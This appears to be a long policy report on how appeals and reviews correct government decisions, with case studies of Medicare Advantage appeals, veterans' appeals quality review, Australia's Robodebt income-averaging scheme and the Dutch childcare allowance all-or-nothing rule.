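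Such rates can be unstable in small systems. The State of Indiana's *Grievance and Appeal Statistics* show that outside reviewers overturned the insurer's decision in about 13% of the health insurance appeals they decided in 2023 and about 43% in 2025. There were only about 160 to 230 cases a year. In 2025 insurers upheld 916 refusals on internal appeal, and people filed 163 external appeals.

Selection may not fully explain the 3% rate in Medicare Advantage. The contractor reads a file that the insurer compiled, so it could be missing the same errors as the insurer. The rate is compatible with excellent internal review, but also with an outside reviewer who adds almost nothing. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require an independent check of a random sample of the refusals that both upheld.

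### What automatic forwarding does to insurers

Outside review can change what insurers do before any case reaches the contractor. In Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and the insurance marketplace, upheld refusals are not automatically forwarded to an outside reviewer. In 2025, private insurers running Medicaid plans overturned 47% of appealed refusals and marketplace insurers overturned 43%, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that insurers look harder at their own refusals when they know an outsider will see every one they uphold. The three programmes differ in their patients and rules, so the comparison supports the inspectors' suggestion but does not prove it.

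Insurers also have a financial incentive to handle appeals well, because Medicare's public star ratings, which affect their bonuses, take account of how often the contractor agrees with them. The Commonwealth Fund thinks this may have led insurers to improve their handling of appeals, though it is unsure that the incentive is strong enough.

An insurer can do well on that measure without making better first decisions. It can refuse freely, approve nearly everything that anybody appeals and send the contractor only refusals that are easy to defend. The figures for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024 look like this. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its refusals that people appealed.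 Some of the reversals may have followed new documents. Even so, they don't help patients who never appeal.

### A random test of internal quality review

Organisations can check decisions at random so that review doesn't depend on who complains. Thomas and Tomlinson favour more of this quality control, and cite an argument from the 1970s that it improves initial decisions more than tribunals can, because it also reaches people who never appeal. They report that DWP decision-makers each have only a couple of their decisions checked a year.

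The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide appeals over refused benefits, ran a far larger programme. For more than a decade, the board randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time staff lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court later reversed.

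Random selection made this a natural experiment, so the reviewed drafts should have differed from the others only by chance in difficulty, in the judges who wrote them and in the veterans they concerned. If review worked, the reviewed decisions should have been appealed or reversed less often. Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, compared the two groups using the board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016.

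The study found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. It covered enough cases to give precise estimates, so the result can't be attributed to a small sample. During the same period, the board usually reported accuracy rates above 90%.

Ho and colleagues' explanation is that the board used one programme for two conflicting purposes. Each error the lawyers recorded gave a judge the chance to correct a decision, but it also lowered the accuracy rate the board used to show its performance. Counting only "undebatable" errors kept the rate high. Ho and colleagues concluded from the internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design.

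Such a programme could achieve little. If the reported accuracy is 94%, the lawyers have objected to 6 drafts in every 100. Even if the judge corrects all six, the other 94 go out unchanged, including those that the court would send back for reasons the lawyers did not count.

The study tested a check that defined error much more narrowly than the court did, so it does not show that checking a decision a second time is useless. The board's accuracy rate and the DWP's 80% target are both flawed measures because results look better when reviewers find fewer errors. A better measure would be how often an outside body finds errors in a random sample of decisions that internal review had passed.

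### Making internal review work

The best defence of internal review is that a department that regularly has to explain itself to outsiders can learn to make better decisions, and can apply what it learns to far more cases than the outsiders will ever hear. This defence does not depend on trusting organisations to correct themselves. Thomas and Tomlinson cite research from the early 1990s which found that British officials who often appeared before tribunals became more careful, gathered enough evidence and weighed it more impartially. In a 2012 pilot, tribunals told the DWP the main reason for each appeal they allowed. Decision-makers said that the feedback helped, though their opinion is weaker evidence than a fall in errors would be.

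Exposure to tribunals does not always have this effect, and whether it does can depend on who handles the organisation's defeats. The Home Office claimed to learn from tribunal decisions but routinely challenged the ones it lost, even after a higher tribunal had criticised the practice. The share of asylum appeals that succeeded rose from 22% in 2007 to 41% in 2016. By contrast, the DWP has a unit that turns down many of the requests officials make to challenge a tribunal's ruling and explains to them why the ruling contains no error of law.

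The usual safeguard is to have separate staff conduct the review, which sensibly keeps people from judging their own work, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy. When the inspector compared immigration reviewers, those overseas were generally more thorough than the separate unit in Britain, even though they were not separate from the original decision-makers. The inspector also found no sign of bias among the overseas reviewers. Seniority, training and time may matter more than whether the reviewer works in a separate office. Separation also cannot help with a rule error if both offices use the same manual.

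The case for gathering fresh evidence during a review is better supported. The DWP's experience in 2019 suggests that reviewers change more decisions when they contact claimants, and claimants succeed more often at tribunals partly because tribunals ask questions. A reviewer who only rereads the file tends to repeat the first official's misunderstandings. For decisions made with AI, the equivalent of contacting the claimant is checking the inputs with the person affected, because rerunning the program on the same data will normally give the same answer.

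Neither safeguard deals with the reviewer who thinks that the rule itself is wrong. In the worked example from the previous section, internal reviewers received 600 valid complaints about one unlawful rule and corrected 30 of the decisions. If the agency had recorded the ground of each complaint, it would have had 600 reports of the same fault without waiting for a tribunal. To keep such reports from going unanswered, the reviewer needs the power to send the question to someone who can suspend or change the rule, and that person should have to reply in writing.

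Britain's tax authority, HMRC, comes closest to this among the departments Thomas and Tomlinson describe. It moved its reviews and litigation into a legal office of about 900 people, which decides whether cases should go to a tribunal and sends a team to local offices to find recurring problems. HMRC officials say the office now has more influence over how their colleagues make decisions. The account comes largely from HMRC itself and includes no figures on whether first decisions improved.

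## Tribunals that decide one case at a time: Robodebt

Internal reviewers tend to uphold a bad rule because they apply it themselves. An outside tribunal should do better, and in the Robodebt affair it mostly did. Between 2016 and 2022 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard welfare appeals until 2024, issued 431 decisions rejecting the scheme's method of calculating debts. The government appealed none of the first-tier rulings against the method, but kept using it on everyone else until November 2019.

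### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. The Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, obtained each person's yearly earnings, as reported by employers, from the tax office. A program compared these earnings with what the person had told Centrelink. If the figures differed, the person had to go online and explain why.

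The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described how the program treated people who did not reply or whose explanation failed. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the program divided the employer's earnings total evenly among the fortnights in a period, often the employment period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average every fortnight.

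Suppose Daniel earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a tax year and then loses his job. He claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His employer's tax return gives the whole year as the period of employment. To keep the sums simple, assume that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and that Centrelink deducts 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$200 in a fortnight.

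| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit Centrelink paid | Not claimed | A$600 |
| Correct benefit | Not claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit according to the program | Not claimed | A$200 |

The program calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. The scheme's 10% "recovery fee" raises the debt to A$5,720, although Daniel owes nothing. If his employer had entered the date he left, the program would have spread his wages over only the first 13 fortnights and calculated no debt.

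The yearly total is correct in both versions. The mistake arises because the law bases the benefit on what a person received each fortnight, which a yearly total can't show. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not have such steady earnings. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

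### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, Centrelink had matched its records with tax data for years and had occasionally averaged earnings, often with the person's agreement. Robodebt changed the number of cases and who had to produce the evidence. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that officers had previously checked the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person and the employer for more information. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each tax year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, about 14 times as many per year.

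The commission doubted that so much money remained to be found. A discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had probably already found most of the real debts in the 20,000 files they had reviewed for each year.

The department could work at this scale because it no longer collected the evidence itself. Daniel received an income figure and had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told him to keep. If he could not, the department treated the average as proof of his debt. According to the extracts in Self Employed Australia, the pilot's results had already implied that 60% of the planned checks would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

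In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The government went ahead without changing the law.

### Inside Centrelink

One of Centrelink's authorised review officers would conduct Daniel's first formal review. If he could show when he left his job, the officer could replace the averages with his real earnings and cancel the debt. That would settle his case, but Centrelink would still be using the same method.

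Without documents he would have a harder time. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the commission that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. But *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the department believed it could rely on tax data when it could not reach an employer. Bundy described averaging as a last resort, and the commission's lawyer replied that there were other ways to get the information. The department used averaging after two failed attempts to contact the recipient, which makes it closer to a default than a last resort.

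Some people may not have reached a review officer. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* cites evidence that Centrelink refused some requests for formal review and diverted others to a less formal reassessment. People also complained of inadequate reasons and conflicting advice about their rights. A Centrelink whistle-blower alleged in January 2017 that staff could not check the program's results against evidence that people or employers had already supplied. If so, the department might have sent Daniel the debt even though it already had his payslips.

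Nobody knows how many people lost an internal review or gave up after one. Services Australia publishes no figures on its internal reviews, and the department had not labelled Robodebt cases in its files. Officials could count the cases that reached the tribunal only by inspecting debt files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings. Carney says this was not feasible for internal reviews.

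Carney estimates that one in every 2,000 mistaken debts reached external review. The commission's count of tribunal rulings implies a slightly higher share, about one in 1,500 of the 794,000 debts.

### What the tribunal decided

Welfare appeals went first to the tribunal's lower tier, where a member questioned the applicant in private, normally without the department present. The tribunal did not publish lower-tier decisions. Either side could then ask for a second hearing before the upper tier, where both had to take part and the tribunal usually published its decision.

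Public sources disagree about how many rulings went against averaging. Shorten, a government minister, gives 424 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Kyrou gives 431, citing the commission's report, and The Canberra Times takes the same number from it, so 431 is the better figure. Both put the number of rulings that accepted averaging at about 114, so the tribunal rejected averaging in about 79% of these cases.

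In each of the 431 rulings, the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, but only some rulings held that debts based on averaging were unlawful. Those rulings were more far-reaching because a finding that the method is unlawful applies to every file, whatever evidence the person has kept, while a department can treat a failure of proof as a problem with one file.

The 114 favourable rulings gave averaging less support than their number suggests. The commission found that the members who made them had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles relevant to whether averaging was lawful. Most members who accepted averaging had therefore not answered the legal argument against it, though the department could still cite their rulings as proof that the tribunal was divided.

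Terry Carney, whose later work on welfare review is cited throughout this report, was then a member of the tribunal. On 8 March 2017 he gave the first of five decisions that Robodebt debts were unlawful. Before the hearing he used a statutory power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and he invited it to attend. The department did not attend. Its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averages from annual tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

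In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment, after almost 40 years of service. Crikey presents this as a punishment and notes that Andrea Treble, another member who had found flaws in Centrelink's calculations that March, had also gone by September. Commissioner Holmes, however, found too little evidence to infer that removing Carney and others was an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the scheme.

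### Why correct rulings did not stop the scheme

Because the rulings were secret, each new applicant had to start again. Daniel could not cite Carney's decision because he could not know that it existed, and another tribunal member might not know either. The department knew about the ruling but did not tell later members. Kyrou says it should have, because government bodies have a duty to act as model litigants, which requires them to conduct cases fairly.

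Even a member who knew of the decision did not have to follow it, because one member's ruling did not bind another. The commission found that the department felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and keep averaging because not every member had ruled against it.

An appeal could have settled the question, but only the department had a reason to bring one. People whose debts the tribunal had cancelled had nothing to appeal, so the more often the lower tier reached the right answer, the fewer cases applicants could take further. Those who lost could go to the upper tier, but they had the least reason to think the law was on their side.

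The department's lawyers reviewed the adverse rulings and concluded that there was no ground for a challenge because the rulings contained no error of law. This was a poor reason for not going to the upper tier, which would have heard the case afresh. It was an even worse reason for continuing to use averaging, because if Carney had made no legal error in holding that averaging could not create a debt, the department had no lawful basis for using it to raise more debts.

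A memo from May 2018 gives a more revealing reason, recommending against challenging a ruling because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach. The government also had a financial incentive not to challenge rulings. It eventually had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion in debts, or about A$2,200 for each debt. At that average, losing 431 cases would cost less than A$1 million, while defending the method in public put the other A$1.75 billion at risk.

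Warnings also failed to reach the people who could have acted on them. Bundy told the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, she says that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is reasonable, but the department's lawyers were already examining adverse rulings and could have sent her the important ones. These rulings did not reach the department's secretary either, although the law required the secretary to have due regard to them.

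The tribunal's overall results would not have revealed the problem either. Carney puts Robodebt at about 1% of the lower tier's social security caseload, too little to change the overturn rate noticeably. A rule error that produces more appeals can change that rate clearly. In 2023–24, when the tribunal ruled against Centrelink's income apportionment method, the share of social security payment decisions that the lower tier changed rose from 26% to 49%, according to the Administrative Review Council. Robodebt would have been visible only in a count of the reasons Centrelink lost each case.

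### The court case that ended averaging

Carney published his argument in a law journal in 2018. The article, together with another tribunal ruling, led the Department of Social Services to ask a private law firm for advice. That August, the firm advised in a draft that averaging was impermissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme in 2017 but had not stopped it.

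A Federal Court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, finally ended averaging. On 27 November 2019 the court declared that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government consented to the order, according to the royal commission's terms of reference in barnoldlaw (2022), so there was no contested judgment. Carney writes that the order treated the decision to raise the debt as legally "irrational" because no evidence capable of proving the debt supported it. He had made much the same point in the tribunal.

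That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records. The announcement came two years and eight months after Carney's first decision and nearly five years after the in-house legal advice. The scheme formally ended in June 2020.

In 2021, in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court considered the delay. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge's view that the government could have spared people financial hardship and distress by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

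Courts can act faster than this. Carney compares Robodebt with a 1977 case about the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefit over the summer. The High Court ruled on that case within months. This suggests that most of the Robodebt delay came before the case reached a court, while hundreds of correct tribunal rulings stayed in private files.

### Repairing the link between one ruling and the next

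Five of the commission's recommendations deal with how tribunal rulings reach people who can change a rule. The Australian Government accepted all five, and its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists their status as of November 2024. The table adds later developments.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1: Services Australia should identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and alert senior officials | Senior officials did not act on adverse rulings | Ongoing in November 2024; the agency has since promised legal reviews of its defeats |
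| 20.2: Train agency lawyers on appeals, fair conduct in litigation and their duty to heed rulings | Lawyers neither appealed nor told later tribunal members about adverse rulings | Ongoing in November 2024 |
| 20.3: The Department of Social Services should bring significant rulings to its secretary's attention | The secretary did not learn of the rulings | Listed as implemented; Services Australia must notify the department of significant rulings |
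| 20.4: The new tribunal should publish important lower-tier social security decisions | Applicants and the public could not see the rulings | The 2024 Act requires publication |
| 20.5: Restore the Administrative Review Council | No body was watching for patterns in tribunal cases | The Council was meeting by March 2025 |

The last of these reversed the government's decision to stop funding the Council, which it made in the same 2015–16 budget that introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks a working Council would probably have called publicly for the scheme to end. Carney, writing in 2026 and citing a government update from that March, considers the overhaul of the review system largely complete.

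Parliament also gave the new tribunal powers that the five recommendations did not mention. The tribunal can now require the department to take part in a first hearing, whereas in 2017 Carney could only demand written submissions. A person who loses at that hearing can appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law without going through the second tier.

Kyrou, who became the new tribunal's first President, described how these powers could have worked against Robodebt. After Carney's ruling in March 2017, a senior member would have reported the problem to the President, who would have sent the next averaging case to the special panel for significant issues. The department would have had to attend, and the tribunal would have published a ruling that carried weight in later cases.

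Kyrou's account is plausible, though he was describing an institution he was about to lead. He also admits that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the case on generous terms. The President could still have warned ministers and the Council, but neither would have had to stop the scheme.

The publication rule also has a gap. The President must publish a decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. This clearly covers a ruling that averaging is unlawful, but a ruling that the department has failed to prove Daniel's debt may look too ordinary to publish unless somebody notices that there are hundreds like it.

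The new system has already faced one test, over income apportionment, with mixed results. A senior panel of the old tribunal ruled against the method in 2024, and the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. In December 2024 the new tribunal issued its first formal notice of a systemic problem, on the same issue. Carney thinks it passed this part of the test easily. But the restored Council, which was meant to investigate such problems, declined to open an inquiry in March 2025.

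Australia's welfare system also automatically cancelled some jobseekers' payments and imposed other penalties in ways that the law had not allowed since April 2022. Carney reports that the tribunal neither detected nor referred the problem, and that the responsible department paused the cancellations itself, very late. Much of this happened before the new tribunal opened, so it only partly tests the reforms. But the tribunal can still use its new powers only on errors that people bring to it.

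### Is the individual case enough?

Members of the old tribunal could fairly reply that stopping Robodebt was not their job. In each case they had one applicant and one file, and in 431 cases they reached a result that protected the applicant. A tribunal cannot rewrite a department's program, and it would be odd to call the tribunal a failure when the department ignored its rulings. Members who spend time on wider problems also have less time for the people waiting. The typical first-tier case already took 15 weeks in 2023–24, up from nine weeks three years earlier.

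This is a good defence of the members, but a weaker one of the tribunal as an institution. Australia has long expected its tribunals to improve government decisions as well as correct them, and the secretary's duty to heed their rulings makes sense only if the rulings matter beyond a single case. Only the department and the tribunal had access to all the decisions about averaging. Someone at the tribunal could have counted the rulings and published the important ones without any member having to investigate the whole scheme. Senior members and staff can do that work, as the new Act largely provides, while other members concentrate on the case in front of them.

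Giving one ruling more influence is risky. Under the old system, the roughly 114 decisions that accepted averaging did not stop other members from rejecting it. If one of those cases had gone to a special panel in 2017 and the panel had made the same mistake, its ruling would have carried weight in every similar case until a court corrected it. The department could then have cited the tribunal's own guidance to defend averaging, and people like Daniel might have lost appeals they otherwise would have won.

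## Appeal courts that accept the agency's rule: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian tribunal mostly rejected averaging, but the government kept using it. In the Netherlands, the highest general administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the agency's rule, and the lower courts eventually applied it. From 2011 to October 2019, the Council held that parents who could not prove they had paid all of a year's childcare costs had no right to any childcare allowance for that year, so a parent who could not account for a few hundred euros could owe thousands.

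The allowance dates from 2005 and covers part of working parents' childcare costs. The share depends on income, and the parent pays the rest, known as the own contribution. Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority, pays monthly advances and calculates the final entitlement after the year ends. Until 2009 it did little checking. It then began to check systematically, going back to 2005, so some parents received repayment demands covering several years at once.

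### Choosing whom to check and setting the debt

Toeslagen used a self-learning model to help choose whom to check. The model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined the high-scoring ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

Other checks began with suspicion of a business. In 2014 a fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and Toeslagen stopped the allowances of about 232 families who used it. According to the National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* (2017), Toeslagen announced the stop before it asked the parents for evidence. It later reclaimed the allowance for the earlier months of that year from almost all of the families.

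A separate rule, "all or nothing", determined the size of the debt. If a parent could not prove that they had paid the full annual cost, including their own contribution, Toeslagen set the allowance to zero and reclaimed every advance.

An invented example separates the effect of the model's bias from the effect of the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose that 10,000 Dutch parents and 10,000 foreign parents keep equally good records, and that one parent in ten in each group has a €300 gap in the records behind a €9,000 allowance. If the model sends 5% of the Dutch parents and 15% of the foreign parents for a check, staff find about 50 gaps in the first group and 150 in the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each parent found to have a gap owes the full €9,000, so the Dutch parents owe €450,000 in total and the foreign parents €1.35 million. If each owed only the €300, the totals would fall by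 97%, to €15,000 and €45,000, but the foreign parents as a group would still owe three times as much. Removing the model's bias instead would end that difference, but each parent found to have a gap would still owe €9,000.

The appeals put only the agency's rule before the judges. The Council of State (Raad van State) examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It reports that no parent complained on appeal about risk profiles or the use of nationality, and that these practices did not come to light in the appeals. Parents had never seen their risk scores, so they could hardly complain about them. Even if a parent had proved that nationality prompted the check, the gap in their records would have remained.

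Carney's argument against letting people challenge a tool that only selects files for a fraud check is weak in this case. A family that was checked could lose its whole allowance over a small gap, so a biased choice of whom to check did serious harm.

### From objection to the highest court

One parent's case shows how long a challenge could take. The parent's childcare in 2009 cost €9,589, of which €296 lacked proof of payment. The parent went to court over a decision from August 2014, and the Council of State ruled in June 2016, about seven years after the care.

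A challenge began with an objection to Toeslagen itself. The agency rarely held hearings on objections and, according to the Raad van State review, made too little use of them to correct mistakes or reconsider decisions in light of individual facts. Parents could get subsidised legal aid for an appeal but not for an objection. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member complained that parents had waited years for an answer. The government had already admitted, in its reply to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2017), that Toeslagen had not properly told some parents which of their documents were wrong.

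For each year, parents also received separate decisions on the advance, the entitlement, the repayment and any payment plan. They had to challenge each one, because the courts treat an unchallenged decision as lawful.

The parent could then appeal to a district court, which could consider the merits only if the parent had paid the fee and filed the grounds of appeal on time. Many parents had no lawyer, and the courts dismissed many appeals on these formal points. A judge who reached the merits could examine only the parts of the decision that the parent had disputed.

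The file was often a weak basis for a judgment. Parents found that papers they had sent to Toeslagen were missing from the file, and the Council of State sometimes let them submit the papers again. Outside investigators later established that Toeslagen had withheld documents, but this had not come out in the Council's own hearings. In one case reported by the tax news service Nextens, a parent lost while the tax authority was withholding the underlying file, which a judge later ordered it to release.

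In the €296 case, the parent argued that the missing sum was only 3% of the total cost. Toeslagen overlooked small "rounding differences", but it measured them against the parent's own contribution, and the Council of State agreed with this method. Measured that way, the gap was 23%, too large to overlook. These percentages imply an own contribution of about €1,275 and an allowance of about €8,300. On the court's reading, the parent had no right to any of the allowance. If the allowance had instead been reduced in proportion to the costs the parent could prove, it would have fallen by about €257.

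### How the rule spread to smaller gaps

In the first cases, in 2011, the Council of State dealt with parents who had little or no proof of payment. One parent could account for only about €1,600 of €60,000. The court held that parents must show that they had incurred costs and how much, which is a sensible requirement for a benefit that reimburses costs.

The later cases in the table come from the same review and from the accompanying report by its legal working group, Raad van State's *Verslag werkgroep juridische reflectie*.

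| Ruling | Amount to account for | Not proved | Share | The court's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% | Parents must prove their costs |
| December 2012 | €9,275 | €1,999 | 22% | Part payment gives no right to an allowance |
| June 2016 | €9,589 | €296 | 3% | The statute leaves no room for proportionality |
| January 2018 | €17,061 | €190 | 1% | The same reading |
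| October 2019 | €15,769 | €2,174 | 14% | Part payment can give a right to a smaller allowance |

In December 2012 a parent argued that he should at least receive an allowance for the €7,276 he had demonstrably paid. The court did not answer this argument and cited its 2011 rulings, which contained no reasoning about part payment. It thus extended a rule for people who had proved nothing to people who had proved most of their costs, without explaining why in any judgment.

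The court explained its reasoning in April 2014. It said that the allowance depends on the hours and price the parent has agreed with the childcare provider, and that the law requires a written agreement. It concluded that a parent who had not paid the agreed sum on time, and had not reported a change to the agreement, had not received childcare under that agreement and so had no right to an allowance.

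The weak step in the court's reasoning is the inference that a parent who underpaid had no agreement. A tenant who pays 95% of the rent still occupies the flat under the lease and owes the other 5%. Once the court had adopted this inference, it applied to a shortfall of €200 as much as to one of €2,000. According to the Raad van State legal working group, Toeslagen began to cite the relevant provision in its decisions, including those where the parent had paid part of the own contribution. The court then accepted these harsher decisions because they followed from the same reasoning.

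One lower court, the Rotterdam District Court, caught the error and awarded allowances in proportion to the costs parents had paid. It also sent its arguments to the Council of State in a letter, and judges from both levels discussed them at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council never replied to the letter or addressed the arguments in its rulings.

Toeslagen appealed against the rulings that favoured proportional allowances. Between July 2014 and March 2017 the Council of State upheld 19 of its appeals, and the Rotterdam district court adopted the Council's position. Unlike the Australian government, Toeslagen had reason to seek appeals, since each win confirmed its rule. The Council had accepted the agency's reading, so the agency could now cite the Council's case law in its defence. In a note on another ruling for a parent, one official objected that the district court had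 departed from that settled case law by looking at only part of the year.

### The €190 case

The ruling of 17 January 2018 has become a standard example of the rule's harshness. The Raad van State review describes a parent who could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands of euros. Its annex gives the allowance as €17,061, so the €190 would be 1.1% of it.

The Raad van State legal working group gives a fuller account. The childcare cost €17,061, while the advance was €18,067. The parent had therefore received €1,006 more than the care cost, and would have owed that much under any sensible rule. Adding the unproved €190 brings the minimum to €1,196, before any own contribution. The court also left open whether two further items, together worth more than €2,000, belonged to that year. If they did not, the true gap was about €2,200.

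The rule was still harsh, because it put the whole €18,067 at risk. But a proportional rule would also have left this parent with a substantial bill, so the €296 case illustrates the harshness more clearly.

### How many appeals, and how many mistakes

From 2008 to 2020 the Council of State handled 1,875 childcare appeals. It ruled in 1,591, and the parties withdrew the other 284. About 1,000 of the rulings concerned allowances that Toeslagen had set to zero. These figures do not show how many parents the court wrongly turned away. Some of the 1,000 cases involved parents who could not prove any payment, and the review argues that a proportional rule would have left them with the same debt. Other parents would have owed less, but still a large sum. In one of the October 2019 cases, a parent could not account for €8,016 of €15,937 for 2015, so about half the allowance would have been repayable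 even under a proportional rule.

According to the review, large gaps became rarer after 2015 and small ones more common. This may be right, but the review's annex is poor evidence for it. Some of the examples were chosen to illustrate particular situations and the rest arbitrarily, and the cases from 2016 and 2017 include gaps of 45%, 53% and 80%.

Childcare accounted for only 1% of the court's 160,821 rulings in those years. As with Robodebt, cases involving a serious rule error were too small a share of the caseload to stand out in the totals. The Dutch judges, however, knew about the error, and they kept the rule after discussing it intensively in 2014 and again in 2016.

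### Why an independent court repeated the error

The judges ruled against the agency on other points. In 2016 they set a five-year limit on reclaiming allowances, although the statute contained none. In March 2017 they held that Toeslagen had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments when it stopped the allowance of a parent in the Eindhoven group. They also relaxed the all-or-nothing rule for such parents. A lack of formal independence or a general bias towards the government therefore explains little about why they accepted the agency's rule.

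The court's reading of the statute was a bigger obstacle, and it led to what the review calls a legal trap of the court's own making. Dutch law requires agencies to avoid consequences out of proportion to a decision's purpose, but only where the statute leaves them a choice. Once the court had decided that the Childcare Act required a zero allowance, it could not use proportionality to soften the result. It had to revisit its reading of the Act, which became harder with every case it decided on that basis.

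The court also placed great weight on uniformity. A highest court must ensure that similar cases end the same way, and more than sixty judges took part in the childcare cases over the years. Some judges and staff lawyers recalled that colleagues stressed this duty so strongly that it was hard to raise doubts about an unfair result. Uniformity helps people know what to expect, but if the rule is wrong, every parent gets the same wrong answer. Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming* (2021), the report of a second working group, recommends somewhat less focus on uniformity and more room for the individual.

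Judges trusted what Toeslagen told them about the consequences for parents. When they asked at hearings how a parent would cope, its representatives said the parent could have a payment plan unless the debt was due to intent or gross negligence. Instalments would reflect what the parent could afford, and after 24 months Toeslagen would not collect the remainder. This made even a large debt look bearable. In practice, Toeslagen left certain other debts out of its calculation of what a parent could afford, so some parents with plans still faced forced collection. The judges saw little of this because disputes over collection went to the civil courts.

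Settlements relieved some of the pressure to change the rule. From 2015 the parties settled about 100 childcare cases at the Council of State, often after a judge had pointed out to Toeslagen that the file contained enough evidence of payment. A settlement could spare a family a ruinous debt, but other families could not cite it. The Council kept no register of settlements and did not tell the district courts about them, so those courts kept applying a rule that the Council itself was avoiding in some of its hardest cases.

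The Raad van State legal working group found only two authors who had criticised the rule in legal journals before October 2019. They were the tax adviser H.A. Elbert in 2018 and the law professor Michiel Scheltema in 2019. Scheltema gave the example of a parent who receives €10,000, fails to prove payment of the last €300 of their own contribution and has to repay all €10,000. Several of the court's judges heard the lecture on which his 2019 article was based, and the working group says it helped change their minds. But the court had had Rotterdam's arguments for more than five years by then, so the lack of earlier criticism in journals does not excuse its delay.

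These explanations come mostly from the court itself, which ran the inquiry using confidential interviews. An external committee that followed the work reported that it could not tell how hard the interviewers had pressed or how many people shared particular views. The committee had specifically asked whether the court's culture had contributed to the delay, but did not get a clear answer. The account of the case law is easier to trust, because anyone can compare it with the published rulings.

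### Did the statute leave a choice?

The court's first defence of its early reading is that softening the rule would have overridden a choice elected politicians had made more than once. Parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The Council of State's separate advisory division had warned in 2004 that a benefit on this scale needed one, but the government ignored the advice and parliament voted down amendments to the same effect. Later, amid reports of benefit fraud, members of parliament repeatedly pressed ministers to be stricter and rejected a motion for more leniency.

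Toeslagen added that it could check only a small share of claims, and that parents would have nothing to lose by overstating their costs if they lost only the excess when caught. Refusing a whole subsidy to someone who breaks its conditions is also common in Dutch law.

The incentive argument supports some penalty, but not the loss of the whole allowance, since a smaller penalty can also deter people. The penalty also applied equally to a parent who lied and a parent who lost a receipt. Some of the judges and lawyers who discussed the issue before the April 2014 ruling drew a better comparison with income tax, where people who claim too large a deduction do not lose their entire refund.

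The argument about parliament is more serious, and some legal scholars accept it. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the president of the court's judicial division, conceded in 2021 that the Childcare Act had allowed a softer reading, but argued that the obstacle was Article 26 of the general act on income-dependent benefits, under which a parent owes the amount to be reclaimed "in its entirety". This provision matters much less if the parent keeps part of the allowance. In the €296 case, a softer reading of the Childcare Act would have left about €257 to reclaim, which the parent could have repaid in full without great hardship. Article 26 was a real obstacle mainly for parents with no entitlement at all, such as victims of fraud by a childminding agency.

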